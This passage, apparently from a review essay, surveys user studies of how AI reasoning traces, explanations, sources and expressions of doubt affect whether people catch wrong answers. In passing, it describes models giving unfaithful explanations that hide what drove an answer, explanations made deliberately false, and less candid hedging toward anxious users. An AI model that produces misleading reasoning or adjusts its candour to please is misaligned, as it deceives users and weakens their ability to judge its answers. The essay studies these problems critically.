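| Least-to-Most | 11 of 50 (22%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 of 50 (14%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
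| Direct answer | 3 of 50 (6%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Majority of several attempts | 0 of 50 (0%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ from what helps them check an answer. Plan-and-Solve, the most popular format, was one of the worst for locating errors, but only two more people chose it than chose plain reasoning. Five others saw no difference between the formats.

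The difference in locating errors is much larger, though it also needs careful interpretation. The percentages leave out readers who hadn't named any step as wrong. The rates among everyone who saw a planted error are 12 of 24 for Plan-and-Solve and 21 of 24 for plain reasoning. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong in either format (23 and 22 of 24), so the formats differed in how well readers could say where the error was. The researchers planted only six errors in each of these two formats, so about four readers saw each one. Two or three errors that happened to be hard to locate in the Plan-and-Solve versions could account for most of the gap.

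Readers' more specific judgements were also better than their overall choice suggests. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose plain reasoning and only five chose Plan-and-Solve. Readers had located the most errors in the first two formats. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, the largest group, 16 people, chose Plan-and-Solve, and only four chose plain reasoning. A visible plan may reassure people without helping them find mistakes, and an overall preference can reflect both qualities.

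How the question is worded therefore matters a great deal to a company choosing how to display reasoning. If it asked which format people liked best overall, it would learn almost nothing from a result of 13 to 11. It would have learned more about which formats worked by asking about finding mistakes, although Least-to-Most also had the highest rate of false alarms.

### Explanations written to mislead

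An explanation can be unfaithful without containing an error like the ones Lim and colleagues planted. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust unfaithful explanations less in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter who gets headline suggestions from an AI assistant. Some suggestions came with the model's own explanation, and others with one that the researchers had told the model to make completely false.

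Participants first rated each suggestion separately on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to any of these ratings, which all averaged close to 4 out of 5. Participants then ranked groups of suggestions by trustworthiness. They ranked suggestions with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, and ranked both above suggestions that came with only a claim that the model had thought deeply about its choice.

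The researchers point out that users normally see one answer at a time, so the ratings are closer to everyday use than the rankings. The ratings suggest that someone who sees only the false explanation will trust it about as much as they would have trusted the ordinary one. But the ratings were already high, which left little room for differences to appear, and participants risked nothing by trusting a bad headline.

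The experiment also can't show that people recognised unfaithfulness when they ranked the explanations. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and the hint tests give good reason to doubt it. They compared an ordinary explanation with one from a model that had been told to mislead. The misleading explanation may have fitted the headline less well, and a reader could notice that without knowing how the model had chosen the headline.

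*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up, although it doesn't repeat the original experiment. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

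| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

These results qualify the earlier ones, because people who saw only one explanation lowered their trust when it contradicted itself or described something that wasn't in the picture. Readers can react to a bad explanation without a better one to compare it with, provided the fault is visible. A missing step lowered trust by only about 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 or more for the other faults. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models.

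About 60% of the readers in Park's experiment missed the omission, even though the first question they answered was whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users don't get that prompt. The typical failure in the hint tests was also an omission, so relying on readers to notice unfaithful reasoning seems risky.

In Park's experiment, people also tended to trust the system more when they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). Most readers already have an opinion on moral questions, so part of what looks like trust in the reasoning may be approval of the conclusion. Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error but barely changed their trust.

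### A quality that readers cannot see

None of these experiments shows whether people like faithfulness itself, because readers can't see it. Suppose two traces give the same chemical argument for answering C on an exam question. In one case the argument led the model to C, while in the other the model followed the professor's opinion and made up the chemistry to match. The traces could be identical word for word, so no reader could prefer the faithful one. If a trace mentions the professor, a reader can react to the mention but still can't tell whether his opinion decided the answer.

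Most of the researchers deliberately set aside faithfulness, meaning whether the displayed reasoning matches what the model did. Fernandes and colleagues studied how people respond to reasoning traces whether or not they are faithful, as did Lim and colleagues. Park and colleagues edited the reasoning themselves, so the flaws they measured were flaws in the argument.

Bhambri and colleagues asked participants about what they called faithfulness, but only by having them rate whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the given facts. For having no major gaps, the raw traces scored 3.33 out of 5 and the summaries scored 4.54. The researchers had told another model to write the summaries by compressing each trace into fewer than 100 words. A summary can't contain more of the original reasoning than its trace, so these ratings probably reflect how complete the text seemed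 to participants.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor recognises the reasoning as flawed. But the doctor's expertise only helps in judging the medicine. Even if an explanation is medically correct, the model may not have used that reasoning to reach its answer.

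One indirect test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions, as it should if it shows them how the model reached its first answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried this with GPT-4. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This shows that people can feel they have learned a lot about a model when they have learned very little. It doesn't prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because an explanation could be faithful to one answer and still be a poor guide to the next.

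To test whether people like faithful reasoning, researchers would have to give them a way to tell which reasoning is faithful. They could label displayed reasoning that had passed a faithfulness test, or let people use two assistants long enough to discover which one's reasoning had misled them.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, ran a similar test on sources. Participants chose which of two answers they trusted more. One was based on relevant documents, and the other was weaker, often because the model had written it from memory. Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. When the researchers added truthful notes, including a plain statement that the weaker answer had no traceable origin, that number rose to 165.

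The experiment suggests that people can respond to hidden weaknesses once a display spells them out, but only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. With the notes in view, some participants still favoured a weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some saw no need for sources for questions of opinion.

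## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people reject wrong answers

When an AI's answer is wrong, the reasoning beside it could expose the mistake or make the answer more convincing. Experiments with older kinds of AI gave confusing results, and explanations often made people trust the system more whether its answer was right or wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the answer with less effort than working it out alone.

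### The cost of checking

Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, the user must either believe the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than solving the maze.

Most explanations don't work like this. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led to the label, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may be faithful, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The user can discover this only by reading the whole review, which she could have done without the AI. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. An explanation that the system made up afterwards is good enough if the user can check the answer with it.

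A checkable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let her recognise the AI's correct answers, she can accept those and classify the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, slightly better than her 0.8 alone.

Finding a mistake in an AI's explanation may not show that its answer is wrong. If the AI says a maze has a way through and the route it gives crosses a wall, another route may still exist. A valid route would confirm that answer, but it would be little help if the question were which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that the user would then need to see the shortest route to each exit. A reasoning trace has the same limits, because a bad step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and a sound argument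 for one option may leave out a better argument for another.

To support their account, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. The remaining three were ambiguous because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, so the pattern illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

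Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time, and measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. Drawing the AI's route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but were harder to follow, and they worked no better than showing the answer alone.

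Paying a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance, as did colouring the route blue from the point where it broke through a wall. None of the people who saw the blue routes accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

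In 2021 Bansal and colleagues gave people explanations for two tasks, judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions in the style of the LSAT. The explanations gave no clear advantage over showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they didn't help because the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any effort, while the explanations for the logic questions were too hard to follow.

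In the final experiment, the researchers measured how much 76 people valued the AI's explanations. Each person could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or 50 for solving it with an explanation as well. If someone turned down the explanation, the next offer for using it rose to 75 credits. If they then accepted, it fell to 62.5, and so on for five choices. The last offer approximated the amount at which the person found the two options equally appealing. People gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for written directions, and about 17 more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one.

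People in this experiment valued the version that helped them and paid for it, although 19 credits were worth only about two cents. But the drawn route was both easier to read and easier to check, so the experiment couldn't test which of the two qualities people valued more. The AI's mistakes also always appeared as a line through a wall, while a language model's mistake can be in a sentence that looks just like the correct ones around it.

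### Exam problems that readers cannot solve

Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem and check the answer themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, in one of five displays, with 25 people assigned to each display. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

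The main measure was false trust, the share of the accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose readers see 100 right and 100 wrong answers, each with its reasoning trace. At the rates in the experiment, they accept 75 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 54/129, or 41.9%. When they see only the answers, they accept 60.4 right and 54.2 wrong, and false trust is 54.2/114.6, or 47.3%.

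| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Answers judged correctly | Reasoning rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | not asked |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
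| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. This describes the post-hoc explanations better than the traces. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Readers with a trace were 1.39 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, compared with 1.11 times for readers who saw only the answer.

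The paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in its own figures, the answer alone had the highest false trust of the five displays. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge whether an answer shown alone was right. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the other displays gave people some useful information.

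The statistical tests don't establish whether the trace works better than the answer alone, because they only compare each display with the arguments for and against. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points for the 15-point rise in accepted right answers. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged several answers. By the same calculation, the tiny difference for wrong answers is consistent with a real change of up to about 14 points in either direction.

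The results suggest that a trace helps people recognise right answers, but they don't show that it makes people better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Readers with a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The effect may depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they couldn't judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a reasoning trace and 46.7% with only the answer. Those who thought they knew the solution immediately did worse with a trace, judging 63.6% correctly compared with 80.0% without it. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the argument about the effort of checking. Someone who can already solve the problem gains little from reading a long trace and might even abandon the right answer because of it.

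### What readers found helpful

Participants also reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the post-hoc explanations highest and the actual trace lowest. But the post-hoc explanations had the least basis for showing how the AI reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after being given the answer and told to explain why it was correct.

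When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, but 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A muddled trace may therefore act as a warning, which a company could remove by tidying its traces to please readers. The results for summaries offer less support for this idea, because people who found a summary unhelpful rejected even more answers, but only 58.3% of their judgments were correct.

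The order of the questions also allows another explanation. Participants judged the answer before rating the reasoning, so rejecting an answer might have led them to rate its reasoning low, rather than the other way around.

### Arguments for and against the answer

The two-sided display was meant to correct one-sided persuasion. DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. Palod and colleagues compare this display to peer review, in which an editor decides after reading about a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

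One of the problems asks for the value of an integral, and the AI's answer is correct. The case for the answer goes through the calculation. The case against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, which would lead to another of the options. This list gives the reader particular steps to check, even though none of them contains an error.

Readers of the two-sided display accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate. The advantage is clearest over one-sided explanations, where the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 1.7 times as high in the main statistical model. The advantage over showing only the answer is less certain. In the same model, people judged more answers correctly with the two-sided display (p = 0.032), but the simple difference of 7.3 points has an interval of −2.6 to 17.0.

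Palod and colleagues write that the two-sided display was the only one to improve on the bare answer for both right and wrong answers, but in their own figures the summary also did, though by less. The two-sided display also wasn't clearly better than the raw trace. Its readers accepted both wrong and right answers about seven percentage points less often than trace readers did, and the two groups had the same overall accuracy. That looks more like extra caution than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

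Extra caution is worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If the tenant gives too little notice, she may owe another month's rent, but if she doubts a correct answer, she only spends ten minutes checking the lease. She would do better with the two-sided display than the trace, though a student checking homework might prefer the trace.

People rated the two-sided display helpful in 72.4% of cases, significantly more often than the trace or the summary. They judged more answers correctly when they found it helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%), so their helpfulness ratings tracked accuracy better than they did for traces. But they still preferred the one-sided explanation, even though they accepted the most wrong answers with it.

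### Sources and visible contradictions

A link to a source lets the user check an answer against something the model didn't write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each time, participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came either by itself or with a paragraph of supporting details, three links, or both.

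| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rating of the justification for wrong answers, from 1 to 7 | Wanted to ask more after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 | 25.6% |

Explanations and sources both made people accept more right answers, but explanations also made them accept more wrong ones, while sources made them accept fewer. Participants rated the justification almost identically whether the explanation supported a right answer (5.52) or a wrong one (5.51). Explanations also made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong.

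The wrong answers were unusually tempting. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and when participants in the main study saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Users would probably accept fewer wrong answers to everyday questions, but the comparison between displays is still informative because every participant saw each kind of display.

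Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When people opened a source, they still accepted most wrong answers, but they rejected 37.0% of them, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open any. Opening sources may not explain the whole difference, because the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of reliability, and one called their absence "a red flag". This rule works only if the links are good. In the experiment, they were all real and mostly accurate, but a user who applied the rule to the model that made up its brownie references would have trusted the answer because of them.

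People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw sources alone (31.8%). With an explanation added, they rejected 23.1%, yet they rated this version higher both as a justification and as a help in deciding. They were slightly less likely to open a source when there was an explanation, although that difference may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation.

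Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Such contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones.

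By contrast, most readers in Park and colleagues' experiment caught the contradictions. The tasks were different, and Park's readers also knew to look for errors, whereas Kim's only had to answer a question about Brazil. People who can spot a contradiction may still miss it when nobody asks them to look.

Kim and colleagues propose that software could find and highlight contradictions. Such a tool would probably be worse at finding missing steps. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task as their human readers, the models were good at catching contradictions and invented details but, like people, much worse at noticing omissions.

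### Interfaces built for checking

Citations often point to a whole document, and finding the relevant sentence takes time. *PaperTrail*, a research tool, is meant to shorten that search. It breaks an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. The reader can see which claims in the answer have no support in the papers and which claims in the papers are missing from the answer.

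In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared the interface of that name, which shows detailed evidence, with ordinary citations in a study of 26 researchers. The researchers questioned an AI about some papers and then edited text it had written. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations, and were no more or less confident in their edited versions. They liked the idea of such detailed evidence but found the interface cluttered, especially since their time was limited.

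Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret this as a gap between trust and behaviour, in which people become suspicious of the text but keep it to avoid tiring work. This may be because, although an "unsupported" label makes a doubtful claim easier to find, the researcher still has to read the papers to work out what the text should say.

The measure of reliance is crude, however. It counts the characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the AI's text into the edited version. Changing a false "not significant" to "significant" barely raises the count, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style raises it a lot. If the researchers fixed more errors with PaperTrail but didn't change more text overall, the count wouldn't show the improvement.

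Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, redesigned the reasoning so that each step states its goal, assumptions and result, and a reader can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can write a correction at that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the later ones.

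The design follows the advice about making checking easy quite closely. In the experiment, 80 people checked four solutions to school-level maths problems, presented either in this format or as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Two of the four solutions were wrong.

| | Redesigned format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
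| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions that feedback put right | 36% | 60% |

People found the redesigned format significantly easier to use and more useful than ordinary reasoning. On average, they did worse with it at judging and correcting solutions, but neither difference was statistically significant. The averages for corrections include only people who had recognised at least one mistake, which 13 of the 37 people using the redesigned format did, compared with 24 of the 43 reading ordinary reasoning. The lower share is another hint that the new format made mistakes harder to see.

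Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the redesigned solutions. Each step was easier to check, but steps that make sense on their own have to repeat information, so the solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones. The two formats also came from different prompts, so their mistakes may not have been equally easy to find. People rated the redesigned format more useful without finding more mistakes, much as Lim and colleagues' readers favoured a format in which they were poor at locating errors.

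An interface can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The measures also made people less likely to accept right answers, so they gained no significant advantage over working without the AI. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

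### When the AI is usually right

In both large comparisons of displays, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Leading models do far better on many everyday questions, and false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the exam experiment. With a trace, they would accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so false trust would fall from 41.9% to 7.4%. With the answer alone, it would fall from 47.3% to 9.1%.

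The ranking of the displays can change too. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta were right for a share *a* of the questions, the two displays would give the same number of correct answers when

0.734*a* + 0.318(1 − *a*) = 0.799*a* + 0.231(1 − *a*)

Adding the explanation makes no overall difference to the number of correct answers when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is about 0.57. Above that, it increases the number, because it persuades people to accept more right answers than wrong ones. Real users would probably come to trust an accurate AI more as they got used to it, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that explanations help more when the AI is more accurate.

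If an AI were right 90% of the time, people who accepted all its answers would get 90% correct. People who kept to the acceptance rates in Kim's experiment would get about 74%, even with the best display. Fok and Weld argue on similar grounds that relying on an AI that turns out to be wrong isn't a mistake if the AI was more likely to be right than the user. By this standard, someone who accepts a very accurate AI's answer without reading the reasoning may be acting sensibly.

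Overall accuracy can be higher even when people reject fewer wrong answers. For the 900 right and 100 wrong exam answers, people would judge about 708 correctly with the one-sided explanation and about 662 with the arguments for and against. A company that measured overall accuracy would choose the one-sided explanation, which participants also rated most helpful. Its users would then reject 42 of the 100 wrong answers, compared with 53 if they saw the arguments for and against.

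## Whether users reward admitted doubt and disagreement

Readers often overlook mistakes in an AI's reasoning, so a plain warning in the answer might help them more. The tenant's assistant could reply "60 days, but I'm not sure". If she has already decided that 30 days is enough, it could tell her that she is probably wrong. Either honest reply could make her like the assistant less.

### What readers infer from an explanation

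When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter it picks can be used to measure its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of readers who saw only the question and the model's explanation. In the paper's example, the model assigns a probability of 46% to answer C, while a reader of the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95%.

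The experiments involved 301 people and three older models. The researchers first measured calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 60% confident in another 20, of which 11 are right. Her confidence is off by 30 percentage points for the first 20 and 5 for the rest, so her calibration error is 17.5 points. With all three models, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

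The choice of questions may explain part of that. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected a higher success rate would have been overconfident whatever the explanations contained.

Their other measure is less open to this objection. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

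| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and little of it reached readers through the explanations.

In a second round of experiments, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the opening phrase expressed more certainty and when the reply was longer. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and the opening phrase, while the longest had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident after the longest replies but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54, versus 0.57 for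 the shortest).

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They used only the existing ratings where the two happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. Both gaps narrowed, so readers can make good use of doubt when it reflects the model's confidence. But it didn't help them answer the questions. They had little knowledge of their own to use, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

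### Doubt when the reader can look things up

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly. In two groups, half of its answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but").

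| | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, general doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | not asked |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | not asked |
| Wish to use the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

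Doubt that the AI expressed in the first person made people less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and they got more answers right. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Doubt expressed in general terms mostly had weaker effects in the same direction, none of them statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising at first, because the researchers added the doubt at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. But the doubt did prompt people to search the web themselves. In the first-person group, they reported doing so for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the plain ones, and searching worked well on these questions. Even so, this group was about as accurate on plain answers (73.6%) as on doubtful ones (75.7%). Occasional doubt may have made people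 more careful with every answer, or the group may by chance have included more careful people.

A short hedge can have a far larger effect when nothing follows it. In the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". In the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73.4% of the answers that opened with first-person doubt. Those answers continued with a fluent paragraph and a list of links, which may have restored much of the confidence the opening removed.

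### Doubt in the reasoning itself

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 participants six factual questions with an AI's answer and its reasoning. Half of the reasoning was sound and half contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither. It appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button.

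| | No cue | Confident cue | Hesitant cue | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Trust in the AI system, from 1 to 5 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.55 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Answers accepted | 91% | 96% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Confidence in own decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 5.96 | 5.31 | 5.77 | 5.47 |

On every measure, the average difference between stock sentences expressing confidence and hesitation was larger than the difference between sound and flawed reasoning. One of the flaws, which readers could see on the screen, placed Miami in California.

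The way the reasoning appeared made no significant difference. Average trust in the information was 3.92 when the reasoning appeared at once, 3.91 when it appeared after a delay and 4.03 when it appeared on request. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

In written comments, several participants praised the AI's expressions of doubt, which had lowered the ratings. One wrote that explicit statements of uncertainty "allowed me to see how much I could trust the AI". These two findings are compatible, because someone who values a warning should trust the answer less after reading it.

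### Penalty or correct response

A fall in trust after an assistant admits doubt is poor evidence that users punish honesty. If a tenant reads "60 days, but I'm not sure" and becomes less confident in the 60 days, she has understood the answer. Punishing honesty would mean doing something more, such as switching from an assistant that admits doubt in the right places to an equally accurate one that never does.

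The medical experiment seems to show a penalty for admitting doubt, because the people who saw first-person doubt were least keen to use the system again. One complained that it was "very non-committal". But this AI was wrong half the time, and people who used it without any expressions of doubt did worse than people who had no AI, so those who became less keen on it were right. Its unreliability alone doesn't explain the drop, though, because general doubt didn't reduce people's wish to use the AI, even though it was equally unreliable and expressed doubt equally often. The first-person wording may have made the AI's weakness easier to notice, or people may dislike an assistant that talks that way.

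None of these experiments compares two equally accurate systems that differ only in how honestly they report doubt. Kim et al. and Sun et al. added expressions of doubt regardless of whether the answer or the reasoning was right. This helps measure the effect of the wording but makes the doubt uninformative. Steyvers et al. matched the doubt to the model's confidence but didn't ask which version people would rather use.

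Users of real products may have had little chance to learn that doubt is informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a review of research on how models express probability, cites evidence that models hedge rarely and inconsistently. In one experiment it covers, models asked to rate their confidence in their explanations gave an average of 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A tenant who writes that she is terrified of losing her deposit may therefore get a less candid answer than one who asks calmly.

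An AI's stated doubt can also be too vague to act on. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Two of them, including one that covered the answer as a whole, made people less confident in their own final answers. People were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but no display widened that difference, so the displays didn't help people see when to hesitate.

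### A wrong answer or no answer

An assistant can go further than hedging and decline to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For the other groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers. Some refusals came without a reason, while others were attributed to conflicting information or a lack of relevant information.

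People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated true answers about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and answers of either kind about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

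The researchers stress that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The reported averages imply accuracy ratings of about 3.9 out of 5 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones. A typical reader therefore thought a false answer was moderately accurate, so the preference doesn't show that people wanted answers they knew to be false. Readers could reasonably be more satisfied with an answer that might well be right than with a refusal that gave no information. Participants also faced no consequences for believing a false answer.

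Refusals didn't make people think better of the answers the system did give. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment, but the caution in this experiment involved no discernment. Each set of refusals replaced as many true answers as false ones, so half of the remaining answers were still false, and users were right not to think better of them. They might think better of the answers from a system that refused mainly when it would have been wrong, but the experiment couldn't test that.

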